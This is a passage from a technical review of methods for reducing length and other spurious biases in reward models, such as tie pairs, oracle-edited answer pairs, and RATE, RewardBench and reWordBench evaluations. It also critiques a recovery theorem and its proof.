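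| Causally aligned | +3.4 | +12.5 |
| Half unrelated query, half aligned | +4.6 | +11.3 |

Srivastava and colleagues' figures contradict their statement that every kind of tie did better than none. On RewardBench, only the training sets with unrelated-query ties did better. On reWordBench, the unrelated-query ties alone did worse than no ties. The edited pairs account for most of the gain on both benchmarks.

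The 1.9-point advantage of unrelated-query ties on RewardBench comes almost entirely from one of its four categories, the difficult chat questions. On those questions, the model without ties scored 7.0 points below RRM, and the model with unrelated-query ties scored 0.7 points above it. In the other three categories, the models with and without these ties scored within 0.3 points of each other.

### Does indifference carry over?

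Labelling two answers a tie under an unrelated query teaches a reward model to ignore every difference between them, including differences in accuracy and completeness. For the method to work, the model has to keep ignoring length on relevant queries while still rewarding accuracy, but the tie labels don't distinguish length from accuracy.

One scoring rule gives a point to an answer that is relevant and complete, and another gives a point to an answer that is relevant and long. In the first two rows below, the complete answer is also the longer one.

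| Pair | Correct label | Relevant and complete | Relevant and long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and long against incomplete and short, right query | First wins | Correct | Correct |
| The same two answers, unrelated query | Tie | Correct | Correct |
| Complete and long against complete and short, right query | Tie | Correct | Wrong |

Only the third row separates the rules, and it requires two equally good answers to the same query. Aligned and paraphrase ties supply such pairs, but unrelated-query ties cannot. RRM has the same limitation. In the earlier calculation, the amount added for length fell from 0.41 to 0.06 because the model had to use the same amount for every pair. A model that can detect off-topic answers would fit the data better by adding 0.41 when both answers are on topic and nothing when neither is.

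There is still good reason to expect some carry-over. A rule such as "longer is better" is easy to learn because it ignores the query, and the ties penalise every rule of this kind. A reward model can still favour length on relevant queries only, but it then has to check relevance first, which makes the shortcut much less simple. Neural networks also tend to reuse the same features in different contexts.

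The evidence from RRM is mixed. On AlpacaEval-2, a test that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, a policy trained with the ordinary reward model wrote 2,416 characters on average. The average was 1,723 with RRM and 1,722 with RRM minus its ties. The new data clearly changed the reward model's response to length on relevant queries, but the change came from the mixed pairs, possibly because the filter had made the winners in those pairs shorter.

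Removing the ties also made little difference to quality. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval-2 fell from 52.5% to 51.7%. On MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of ten, the average score rose from 8.31 to 8.44.

In Crome's results, too, unrelated-query ties did not improve accuracy on reworded answers to relevant queries, whereas aligned ties did. reWordBench measures whether a reward model still picks the better answer, so the comparison doesn't directly test indifference. Still, it suggests that a developer who wants a reward model to ignore style on relevant queries should include ties from relevant queries in its training data.

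### Same content, different length

Kim and colleagues separate length from content with two kinds of answer pairs, both for the original query. In one kind, GPT-4o-mini changes an answer's length but keeps its content, for example by adding or deleting filler. In the other, it changes the content but keeps the length about the same, for example by replacing a correct detail with a vaguer one. They sort lengths into five bins and count two answers in the same bin as equally long.

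GPT-4o-mini started from 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, and produced about 474,000 rewrites of the first kind and 471,000 of the second. A classifier then checked whether each rewrite had kept or changed the content as intended. It accepted about 99% of them, so either GPT-4o-mini was very reliable or the check was lenient.

To find pairs affected by length bias, Kim and colleagues discarded the human labels and ranked each pair with a reference reward model. They then replaced one answer with versions that had the same content but a different length. They counted a pair as biased if the ranking reversed for more than half of these versions, which happened in 47% of pairs. Every pair in the sample had a longer winner, so this figure doesn't describe preference data in general. Some reversals may also come from the rewording, so a fair estimate would need a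 comparison with rewrites that leave the length unchanged.

Suppose the reference model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B, but prefers B once A is cut to B's length. Kim and colleagues add the shortened A and B to the training data as a pair, with B as the winner. They also pair the original A with a version that has the same length but worse content, with A as the winner. These additions came to about 412,000 new pairs.

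The first label relies on the assumption that, at equal length, the reference model's ranking reflects content. The label could be wrong if shortening A removed something useful, or if the reference model is a poor judge. The method doesn't use the human label for the original pair, which might have helped to check this. Shortened A and the original A would make a natural tie pair, but Kim and colleagues leave ties out of their training data.

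The table shows results for reward models of about three billion parameters. The last column gives accuracy on the Chatbot Arena pairs mentioned earlier, in which people preferred the clearly shorter answer.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 48.6% | 24.9% |
| The same, fully retrained on the new pairs | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| The same, retrained through a small add-on | 49.7% | 24.8% |
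| New reward model trained on the new pairs | 48.6% | 50.8% |
| ODIN | 49.6% | 46.3% |

Full retraining removed the strong preference for longer answers. However, guessing would also score 50% in both columns, so these results don't show that the retrained models had learned to judge content. Results on RewardBench 2, a harder test, are no clearer evidence that they had. Kim and colleagues report an average of 25.0% for the existing model and 27.6% after full retraining. But the existing model's scores in the five categories average 29.3%, which is higher than the average for any of the retrained models.

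The policies provide better evidence. In length-adjusted AlpacaEval comparisons with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, the policy trained with the existing reward model won 19.0% of the time, while the one trained with the fully retrained version won 37.2% with answers a little over half as long. The policy trained with ODIN wrote answers of similar length to the latter but won only 12.2% of the time, so shortness alone doesn't explain the improvement. The retrained reward model must have learned something useful that neither RewardBench test measured.

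### Choosing which ties to use

RRM and Crome discard ties on which a baseline model is already close to indifferent. Later theory supports this. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) prove in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that, for a simplified class of policies, training on ties reduces reliance on spurious attributes. A sequel, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, October 2026), works out which ties reduce it most.

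They study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy has an implicit reward for each answer,

β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference model).

Each tie pairs a preferred answer with a copy that differs only in its spurious attributes, and both answer the original query. The margin m is the difference between their implicit rewards and should be zero, so any other value measures reliance on spurious attributes.

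For policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features, Moya and colleagues derive how much a small added weight on one tie reduces this reliance. The reduction is proportional to

tanh(m/2) × alignment.

The first factor is the strength of the tie's push on the policy, which is zero if the policy is already indifferent. The alignment measures whether the push, after the other weights have adjusted, points against the policy's current reliance on spurious attributes. A push in the opposite direction increases that reliance. If the added weights are small, the reductions from different ties add up, so the best set of a given size is the ties with the largest predicted reductions.

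Calculating the alignment takes a lot of computation and requires knowledge of the spurious features. Moya and colleagues show that the margin alone is often a good substitute. If the spurious differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as in the training data, the expected reduction is proportional to m × tanh(m/2). The expected reduction from a tie with a margin of 2 is then about 76 times that from a tie with a margin of 0.2. Developers can therefore rank ties by the size of the margin, which only requires running the policy and the reference model on each answer.

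In a simulation that matched the theory, the predicted reduction had the correct sign for 99.8% of ties. Choosing 100 ties by margin worked as well as choosing about 300 at random. Moya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two artificial tasks:

- In the hotel task, the better of two hotels depends on price, distance and star rating, plus some noise. Seven other details, such as the building's age, go with better hotels in training and worse ones in the test.
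- In the emoji task, the safe answer always wins. It usually has more emojis than the unsafe one in training and fewer in the test.

The table gives test accuracy after training with 500 ties.

| Task | Random ties | Ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The advantage shrinks as the number of ties approaches the size of the pool, because both methods then use mostly the same ones. Ranking by an estimate of the full formula did about as well on hotels as ranking by margin, and slightly worse on emojis, so the extra computation brought no benefit.

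These tasks suit the method unusually well because a program can swap seven fields or delete every emoji without changing anything that matters. When a language model rewrites an ordinary answer, a large margin may come from bias in the policy, or from a rewrite that damaged the answer, in which case the pair isn't really a tie. Selecting the largest margins would include both biased cases and damaged rewrites. Moya and colleagues say they do not address how to construct reliable ties or how many to use.

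Errors in judging equality also limit what ties can correct. In a discussion of *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post by the same team as the first paper, a reader raises the case of answers that look equally good on careful inspection but may not be. According to the reply, such ties cannot make a model better than the careful inspection, but they can still reduce its reliance on features that look good only at a glance.

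## What the recovery theorem for edited answers proves

In the June 2025 version of their paper, Srivastava and colleagues support Crome's edited pairs with a theorem. It shows that, under idealised conditions, pairs in which one causal attribute changes are enough to recover how the true reward depends on all the causal attributes, regardless of how the many unknown spurious attributes behave. The theorem covers only the edited pairs, not the ties.

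### The idealised setting

Every attribute is either +1 or −1, so accuracy is +1 for an accurate answer and −1 for an inaccurate one. There are k causal attributes, C1 to Ck, and ℓ spurious ones. The true reward is a quadratic in the causal attributes:

R* = sum of θi × Ci + sum of θij × Ci × Cj.

It is also sparse, meaning that most of the coefficients θ are zero. The reward model can have extra terms for each spurious attribute, each pair of spurious attributes, and each combination of a causal attribute with a spurious one.

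Each edit flips one randomly chosen causal attribute and holds the other causal attributes at their original values. No spurious attribute is downstream of a causal one in the graph, so the edit leaves the spurious attributes unchanged. Srivastava and colleagues also assume that the regression uses the exact difference in true reward between the two versions, whereas a real label shows only which version is better.

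Crome uses five causal attributes. If there are also 1,000 spurious ones, the reward model has 505,515 coefficients, at most 15 of which are nonzero in the true reward.

### Sparse regression

A regression with more coefficients than observations usually has infinitely many exact fits. Sparse regression chooses among them by assuming that most coefficients are zero. Let F be a table with one row per edited pair and one column per term of the reward model, where each entry is the change in that term. The theorem's estimate is the solution to

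minimise the sum of |b| over all coefficients b, subject to F × b = change in true reward.

Some changes to the true coefficients leave every prediction the same, so the data cannot rule them out. The rule still recovers the true coefficients if every such change is larger in total on the coefficients that should be zero than on the others, because the change then increases the sum and the rule rejects it. Balakrishnan and Olarinre (2020), in *Advanced Statistical Theory I*, call this condition the restricted nullspace property.

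A simpler condition, incoherence, implies it. Incoherence requires the columns to be nearly uncorrelated. The usual measure is the largest absolute entry of FᵀF/m − I, where m is the number of pairs and I is the identity matrix. This is small if every column has a mean square near 1 and the average product of any two columns is near 0. Wainwright (2015), in *High-dimensional statistics*, requires it to be at most a constant divided by the number of nonzero coefficients.

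The theorem bounds the error in the estimated coefficients by a constant times

(sum of the smaller true coefficients) × (4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ)/m)).

The "smaller" coefficients are all but the largest k/80 or so. If they are all zero, recovery is exact. The number of spurious attributes appears only inside the logarithm, so increasing it from a thousand to a million raises the second term by about 41% when k is 5. In IRM's linear theorem, however, the number of environments required grows with the size of the input.

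### Two causal attributes and length

Suppose the causal attributes are accuracy (C1) and completeness (C2), the spurious attribute is length (S), and the true reward is 2 × C1 + C2. The table shows how each term changes in five edited pairs.

| Original answer | Edit | C1 | C2 | S | C1×C2 | C1×S | C2×S | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate, incomplete, long | Make accurate | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
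| Inaccurate, complete, short | Make accurate | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Inaccurate, incomplete, short | Make accurate | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Accurate, incomplete, long | Make complete | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Inaccurate, incomplete, short | Make complete | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

These five equations fix the weight on C1 at 2, the weight on C2 at 1, and the weights on the three products at 0. They do not determine the weight on length, because the length column is all zeros.

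The reward 2 × C1 + C2 + 5 × S therefore fits all five pairs perfectly, although it scores a long, inaccurate, incomplete answer at 2 and a short, accurate, complete one at −2. The minimum-norm rule excludes this reward because a weight on length adds to the sum without improving the fit. So the rule removes the length bias here, while the edited pairs provide no evidence for or against a weight on length. With five causal attributes and 1,000 spurious ones, 500,500 of the 505,515 columns are zero for the same reason.

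### Training without the minimum-norm rule

Crome trains a neural network with the Bradley–Terry loss, and that loss does not include this rule. In a model like the one above, changing the weight on length would not change the loss on edited pairs. Evidence about length would have to come from the ties or from the original preference pairs, which stay in the training data.

The edited pairs can still help with the original ones. In the earlier 100 pairs, the more accurate answer was always longer, so the data fixed only the sum x + y of the two effects. Suppose edited pairs show that accuracy alone adds x = 1.39, enough to win 80% of the time. If the accurate, longer answer also wins 80% of the original pairs, then y = 0, and the reward model can stop relying on length. If it wins 90%, then x + y = 2.20 and y = 0.81. The edits have then separated the two effects, but the reward model learns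 the labellers' bias towards length quite precisely.

Crome complicates this by always labelling the intended winner of an edited pair as the winner. Suppose 5% of the edits fail, so the accurate version wins 95% of the time in the training data. That gives x = 2.94. If labellers chose the accurate, longer answer in 80% of the original pairs, the best fit has y = −1.56, an unintended penalty on length. This is an extreme case, and original pairs in which the accurate answer was shorter would pull y back towards zero.

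Training on edits might also make a neural network rely less on length by helping it measure content more accurately. The theorem doesn't cover this effect because it assumes that attributes are measured perfectly. In the earlier simulation, length had a weight of 0.53 only because the reward model measured content with noise. If training on edits reduced the variance of that noise from 0.5 to 0.1, the weight on length would fall to 0.16. This could partly explain why edited pairs without any ties produced most of Crome's gains.

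### An error in the proof

The proof depends on equation 7, which states that, apart from the columns that are always zero, the incoherence measure is at most 4/k plus sampling error. This bound is correct for two different columns. Accuracy and completeness never change in the same pair, so their product is always zero. Other columns, such as accuracy and accuracy × length, change together in only 1/k of the pairs, and their product is then 4 or −4.

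However, the measure also compares each column with itself. Accuracy changes by 2 or −2 in 1/k of the pairs and by 0 in the rest, so its mean square is 4/k, but the equation holds only if the mean square is close to 1. With k = 100, the mean square is 0.04, which differs from 1 by −0.96, while the largest difference allowed in the equation is about 0.04 in absolute value.

The equation can hold when k is small, but then the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The proof requires the number of large coefficients to be below k/80, so k must be above 80 for exact recovery to cover even one nonzero coefficient. For Crome's five attributes, the proof's constant of 4√2 makes the error bound more than 4.5 times the sum of all the true coefficients, while the minimum-norm rule alone guarantees an error of at most twice that sum.

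An obvious fix is to rescale each column to have a mean square of 1. Suppose k = 100 and 90% of the original answers are long, so S averages 0.8.

| | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Mean square of the accuracy column | 0.04 | 1 |
| Mean product of accuracy and accuracy × length | 0.032 | 0.8 |

Rescaling fixes the first row but ruins the second. The columns looked incoherent because they were mostly zeros, but two such columns can still be almost the same. The standard definition of coherence, as in *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012), divides by the size of the columns, so coherence is 0.8 in both cases.

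According to *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015), the minimum-norm rule recovers any s nonzero coefficients if (2s − 1) × coherence is below 1. At a coherence of 0.032, this condition holds for up to 16 nonzero coefficients, while at 0.8 it holds for only one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the rule may still recover the coefficients when the condition fails.

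The proof also has a smaller mistake at the end. Even if equation 7 were true, the argument would bound the squared error by 4/k, so the bound on the error itself would be √(4/k). For k = 100, that is 0.2 instead of 0.04.

A better proof could not establish the theorem exactly as stated, because its assumptions allow every original answer to be long. In that case, accuracy (C1) and accuracy × length (C1 × S) change identically in every edited pair. If the true reward is 2 × C1, the reward C1 + C1 × S fits just as well and has the same sum of coefficients, so the rule does not favor the true one. Yet this alternative reward counts accuracy only in long answers. A corrected theorem would need some condition on the variety of the original answers, which is the overlap problem again.

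### Edits that move spurious attributes

The assumption that edits leave every spurious attribute unchanged conflicts with the rest of the paper. Srivastava and colleagues added the ties partly because they expect edits to change some spurious attributes.

The minimum-norm rule can actively choose the wrong reward when that happens. Take the same true reward, 2 × C1 + C2, ignore the product terms, and suppose every edit that improves accuracy or completeness also turns a short answer into a long one. The edited pairs then determine only two sums:

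weight on accuracy + weight on length = 2

weight on completeness + weight on length = 1.

The true weights are 2 for accuracy, 1 for completeness and 0 for length, which add up to 3. Weights of 1, 0 and 1 fit equally well and add up to 2, so the rule picks them instead. Length gets credit because a weight of 1 on length can replace a weight of 1 on each of the two causal attributes.

Edits that change several causal attributes at once, as the global-warming rewrites did, break another assumption.

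Srivastava and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the attributes, the quadratic reward and the perfect edits were idealisations, and that the guarantees indicated a possible mechanism more than they predicted real performance. The 2026 version omits the theorem and lists formal guarantees of invariance to spurious attributes as future work. It still mentions the size of "the error vector" after the training loss, but no longer defines that vector.

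### What single-attribute edits still establish

A weaker claim holds without assuming sparsity, quadratic rewards or the minimum-norm rule. If an edit changes one causal attribute and nothing else that affects quality, the difference in true reward between the two versions is the effect of that attribute on that answer. This holds however many spurious attributes there are and however strongly they correlate with quality in the original data. If the edit also leaves the spurious attributes unchanged, a reward model can tell the two versions apart only by responding to the attribute that changed, alone or in combination with others.

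This result concerns sensitivity to causal attributes, and it applies only to the attributes that someone edits. It doesn't imply that length won't affect the reward model's scores when two answers differ in length.

The last limitation could be serious. If the oracle's list omits a causal attribute such as safety, and no edit changes safety, then the column for safety is zero, just like the column for length. The minimum-norm rule would set both weights to zero, so it doesn't distinguish an unedited causal attribute from a spurious one.

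*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) found the same problem in text classification. In its linear model, editing every causal feature recovers a predictor that ignores the spurious ones, but editing only some causal features can be worse than not editing at all. An original text and its edited copy have opposite labels but share all the unedited features, so those features, even the causal ones, no longer help predict the label.

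They also tested this with RoBERTa, a language model, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each training set had 1,400 examples. The table compares ordinary examples with pairs in which people had changed the label by inserting words.

| Test examples | Trained on ordinary examples | Trained on insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Edited by inserting words | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| Edited by replacing words | 75.2% | 67.8% |
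| Edited by changing a negation | 69.3% | 55.0% |

Training on insertions helped with insertions and hurt on the other two kinds of edit. Broader edits, which replaced whole phrases, carried over better.

Crome is less exposed to this problem than the classifier was, because it edits five attributes per query and keeps the original preference pairs. A reward model can still use those pairs to learn about a causal attribute that the oracle missed. But it can also learn the labellers' preference for length from them, and the edited pairs give it no way to distinguish the two.

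## Testing reward models outside their training distribution

A trained reward model may still depend on length despite the ties and the recovery theorem, so researchers have to test for it. One test changes a single attribute of an answer and measures how much the score changes, which directly shows how much the model depends on that attribute. Another checks whether the model still picks the better answer on data unlike its training data. This second test is easier to run and supplies most of the published evidence for RRM and Crome.

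### Rewriting twice

The simplest way to measure an attribute's effect is to compare the average scores of answers with and without it, but the two groups may also differ in other ways. A language model can instead rewrite each answer to add or remove the attribute, although it tends to make other changes too, such as correcting typos. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with these unintended changes by rewriting every answer twice.

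Write Re(A, 1) for a rewrite of answer A that has the attribute, and Re(A, 0) for one that lacks it. The estimated effect of the attribute on the score of A is

r(Q, Re(Re(A, 0), 1)) − r(Q, Re(A, 0)) if A has the attribute

r(Q, Re(A, 1)) − r(Q, Re(Re(A, 1), 0)) if it does not.

RATE averages these differences over all answers and does not use the original answers' scores. If the language model corrects typos whenever it rewrites, both texts in each comparison are free of typos.

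In one experiment, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect a reward model's score. Reber and colleagues added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel. The table shows the scores of two reviews.

| Original review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

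Comparing the originals gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4 for starting with a vowel. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −2.0 and 0, an average of −1.0. RATE compares the two rewrites, which gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05. In the second review, the language model also changed "my girlfriend" to "an ex-girlfriend". The second rewrite kept the "ex", so that change is in both texts that RATE compares.

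Across all the reviews, the first two estimates became more negative as Reber and colleagues added more typos, while RATE stayed near zero. Kim and colleagues' count of length-biased pairs did not include the correction that RATE makes.

RATE is unbiased if the unintended changes follow the same distribution whether the rewrite adds or removes the attribute, and if their effect on the score does not depend on the attribute. The first condition is doubtful when the attribute is length. A language model asked to lengthen an answer may add a useful example, and delete it when asked to shorten the answer. RATE's estimate of the effect of length then includes the value of the example. A different instruction, such as one to add only filler, would give a different estimate. Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity of this kind is unavoidable, and recommend reading the rewrites and refining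 the instructions.

They also applied RATE to several reward models that ranked highly at the time. The estimated effects of length were much smaller than comparing averages suggested, and they conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. That seems too strong as a general claim, because both reward models and ways of adding words vary. One reward model in the study was developed to remove several biases, including length bias, from an earlier one. By RATE's estimate, it had improved less than it seemed, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

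### Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs

*RewardBench* (2024) contains 2,985 queries, each with a better and a worse answer, and measures how often a reward model scores the better one higher. It covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. In its mathematics questions, the correct solution always presents its final answer in a LaTeX box and the incorrect one always puts it under a heading, so a reward model can do well on them just by preferring boxes.

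*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats, and the accuracy of one reward model fell from over 95% to 73%. The swap is one of 28 changes the paper makes to RewardBench, all of which keep the same answer correct. Some changes follow a template, such as adding quotation marks. Others imitate natural noise, such as typos and paraphrases, and the rest target code, mathematics or safety. All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy, often to below chance. The most accurate of the seven conventional reward models lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

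Most of the changes in reWordBench affect both answers alike, so a reward model that only counted words would usually pick the same answer before and after a change. A small loss of accuracy there therefore doesn't show that a reward model ignores length.

A smaller drop in accuracy from unaltered to altered questions can also be misleading, because it can come from lower accuracy on the unaltered ones. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. On difficult chat, this reduced the drop from 16.6 points to 8.7, but over half of that reduction came from accuracy on the unaltered questions falling from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the altered questions rose only from 54.1% to 57.7%. On safety, the drop shrank even though accuracy on the altered questions fell.

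*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 queries, most of them previously unreleased. For most queries, a reward model has to find the one correct answer among four, so guessing gives 25%. The other 102 queries have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, every correct answer should score above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. If "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.0 and a wrong answer 1.8, the order is right, but two equally good answers differ by 1.0 while "green" beats the wrong answer by only 0.2.

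Both versions were still in use in 2026. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) reports a score of 93.9% on the original for an older Skywork model with eight billion parameters, which leaves little room for improvement. Scores on the second version are lower. Malik and colleagues' best result was 84.1%, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports scores from 22.4% for an ordinary reward model with 0.6 billion parameters to 74.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a new method. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses both versions but omits the queries with several correct answers because its judges must choose a single best answer.

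A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the scores of top reward models on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained against them. Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 selection across 113 reward models. In reinforcement learning, however, reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good policies. Some higher-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they came from a different family of language models than the policy.

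### RRM's results

In Liu and colleagues' own tests with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, RRM raised accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose by 14.0 points on difficult chat and 5.4 points on safety, but fell by 4.0 points on reasoning.

They also trained policies with DPO on answers that each reward model had ranked. RRM's policy won 52.5% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval-2, compared with 33.5% for the ordinary reward model's policy and 48.3% for ODIN's. Without the adjustment, its advantage over the ordinary reward model's policy was only 2.2 points, which is still good given that its answers were 29% shorter. On MT-Bench, RRM's policy scored 8.31, well above the ordinary model's 7.27 but slightly below ODIN's 8.39.

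Srivastava and colleagues later trained RRM as a baseline for Crome, so their results are a partial replication. They used the same base model but only UltraFeedback's 60,000 pairs, whereas Liu and colleagues used 700,000 from eight sources. RRM again improved on the plain reward model, by 1.3 points on RewardBench and 3.8 points in length-adjusted comparisons, and this time reasoning improved slightly. But the RRM policy's answers were longer than the plain model's (3,774 characters against 3,572), while Liu and colleagues had found a large reduction. RRM's effect on length therefore seems to depend on the training data or the details of policy training.

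### Crome's results

The table compares the three reward models in Srivastava and colleagues' main setting, where the model reads both answers together. Only the first row, which uses UltraFeedback pairs they held out from training, is in distribution.

| Test | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 74.55% | 75.20% | 74.02% |
| reWordBench | 59.97% | 64.68% | 72.71% |
| RewardBench | 81.22% | 82.54% | 87.84% |
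| RewardBench 2 | 57.97% | 61.97% | 63.56% |

Crome is slightly worse than the others in distribution and better everywhere else. We would expect this if it had stopped using shortcuts that work on UltraFeedback, but also if the oracle's edits had taught it things that the benchmarks test and UltraFeedback doesn't contain.

The RewardBench result is stable over three training runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. It is less stable across base models. The advantage over RRM is 5.3 points with Gemma but only 1.1 with Qwen2.5-7B.

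Srivastava and colleagues also tested the models on the RewardBench pairs in which the better answer is shorter by at least 20 tokens. The plain model was right on 65.25% of these, RRM on 68.60% and Crome on 83.08%. When the minimum difference was raised to 100 tokens, the plain model's accuracy fell by 1.7 points and Crome's did not fall. That suggests Crome relies less on length, but a reward model that favoured short answers would also do well on these pairs. Srivastava and colleagues don't report accuracy on pairs where the better answer is longer. Because a refusal is usually shorter than a harmful answer, the selection probably also includes many safety questions, which Crome is especially good at.

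### Policies selected or trained with Crome

After DPO training, the policy that used Crome won 59.9% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval-2, compared with 56.2% with RRM and 52.4% with the plain model. Without the length adjustment, it won 78.5%, slightly less than RRM's 79.6%.

When Crome and RRM each selected the best of 32 drafts for RewardBench queries, GPT-4 rated Crome's selection better 45.5% of the time and RRM's better 22.0% of the time, with ties making up the rest. Crome's selection won about twice as often as RRM's for every number of drafts from 4 to 32.

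A safety test, WildGuardTest, gives a less favourable picture. The table shows how often the selected answer to a harmful request was itself harmful.

| Drafts to choose from | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

Crome did best in every row, and refusals of harmless requests were about as common as with the other reward models. But more selection led to more harmful answers with all three models, though the increase was slower with Crome. Crome therefore still gives some harmful answers higher scores than safer drafts.

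### Where Crome loses

One reWordBench test appends the incorrect program to the correct one, and the correct program to the incorrect one. The added code never runs, so the ranking should not change. Crome was 31.1 points less accurate than RRM on this test, but 19.8 points more accurate with Qwen as the base model, so the failure may come more from one particular reward model than from the method.

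On difficult chat, Crome scored 3.3 points below RRM when both used the Bradley–Terry form, which scores each answer separately. On RewardBench 2, it scored 61.8% in mathematics, against RRM's 66.1%, and 31.9% in following precise instructions, against RRM's 37.5%. It also scored below the plain model in both. The second loss is a plausible result of training a reward model to ignore form, because these instructions often concern form, such as answering without the letter u. But the losses to RRM amount to eight of 183 mathematics queries and nine of 160 instruction queries, and either could be chance. Crome's gain in factuality, 45 of 475 queries, is more convincing.

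### How much comes from safety

In one reWordBench comparison by Srivastava and colleagues, Crome beat RRM by an average of 9.1 points across 23 types of change. Four of these add a jailbreak, a prompt meant to trick a language model into giving harmful help, and Crome's advantage on them was 50.7, 50.1, 28.0 and 1.8 points. On the other 19, its advantage averaged 4.2 points. Crome's gain on RewardBench was also larger in safety (12.4 points) than in ordinary chat (0.4 points).

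Crome may resist jailbreaks better because the edited pairs taught it to penalize harmful answers, rather than because it ignores spurious attributes. Training on edited pairs without any ties already raised safety accuracy on RewardBench by 13.5 points over RRM. Crome reached 87.0%, close to the 86.3% its oracle scored when it judged the answers itself.

The mathematics questions with swapped answer formats are better evidence that Crome relies less on a shortcut. Crome was 24.5 points more accurate than RRM on those questions, but only 7.1 points more accurate on RewardBench's reasoning questions overall.

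Wu and colleagues had not released reWordBench, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it after consulting them, using GPT-4o for paraphrases where the original used a Llama model. They tested all three reward models on the rebuilt version, so the scores can be compared fairly with each other but not with those in the original reWordBench paper. No independent group appears to have published a replication of Crome.

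### Does the causal structure explain the gains?

In one of five experiments that bear on this question, Srivastava and colleagues replaced the oracle's lists of attributes with five fixed ones: emojis, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. Accuracy on RewardBench was 4.6 points lower on average than with the oracle's attributes. This shows that the choice of attributes matters, but not that the causal graph describes preferences well, since a reward model trained to prefer answers for their emojis should do worse either way. Fluency is also an odd choice for a spurious attribute. A more informative control would have the oracle make each answer better or worse in any way, without listing attributes. If that worked as well, separating out causal attributes would be unnecessary.

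More data does not explain Crome's advantage over RRM. Giving RRM 50% more examples left its accuracy at 82.6% on RewardBench and 64.5% on reWordBench, while Crome with a third fewer examples still reached 86.0% and 73.7%. These runs equalise the number of examples but not the information in them, since only Crome's pairs contain information from the oracle about what makes an answer accurate or safe.

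The oracle's knowledge seems to matter a lot. Crome still beat RRM with a weaker oracle, Gemma-3-27B-IT, but its advantage fell from 8.4 points to 3.2 on reWordBench and from 5.3 to 2.6 on RewardBench. The causal framework and the base model were the same, so the quality of the oracle accounts for much of the difference.

Srivastava and colleagues also argue that Crome does more than copy its oracle, because it scores higher than the oracle on RewardBench. The Crome model trained with Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 87.9%, against 85.0% for Gemini-2.0-Flash itself, and the one trained with Gemma scored 85.2%, against Gemma's 83.0%. However, they tested the oracles without rubrics or special instructions, whereas Crome's training data came from oracles that had first listed the relevant attributes. They did not test an oracle that lists five attributes for each query and then judges the answers by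 them, which would be the obvious comparison. Crome was also trained on UltraFeedback's labels, which the oracle may never have seen.

One plausible reason for the student to beat its teacher, the oracle, is that inserting an error into an answer is easier than finding one. When the oracle damages a correct answer, the edited version is worse by construction, so the oracle can label the pair reliably even if it would have misjudged the comparison. This would be a real advantage of edited pairs, but it would come from more accurate labels rather than from invariance to spurious attributes.

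The results also depend on the preference data. When Srivastava and colleagues used 20,000 queries from the Skywork data set instead of UltraFeedback, the plain model scored 76.4% on reWordBench, RRM 79.7% and Crome 81.6%. The plain model trained on Skywork data did better than Crome trained on UltraFeedback. Crome's advantage over RRM shrank to 1.9 points, and its advantage in safety on RewardBench fell from 12.4 points to 1.2. This fits the explanation that many of the original gains came from filling gaps in UltraFeedback.

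The causal structure may still be useful, since the edits follow from it and work better than the alternatives tested. But the experiments are stronger evidence that targeted edits by a capable oracle improve reward models than that the improvement comes from invariance to spurious attributes.

### Varying the strength of the correlation

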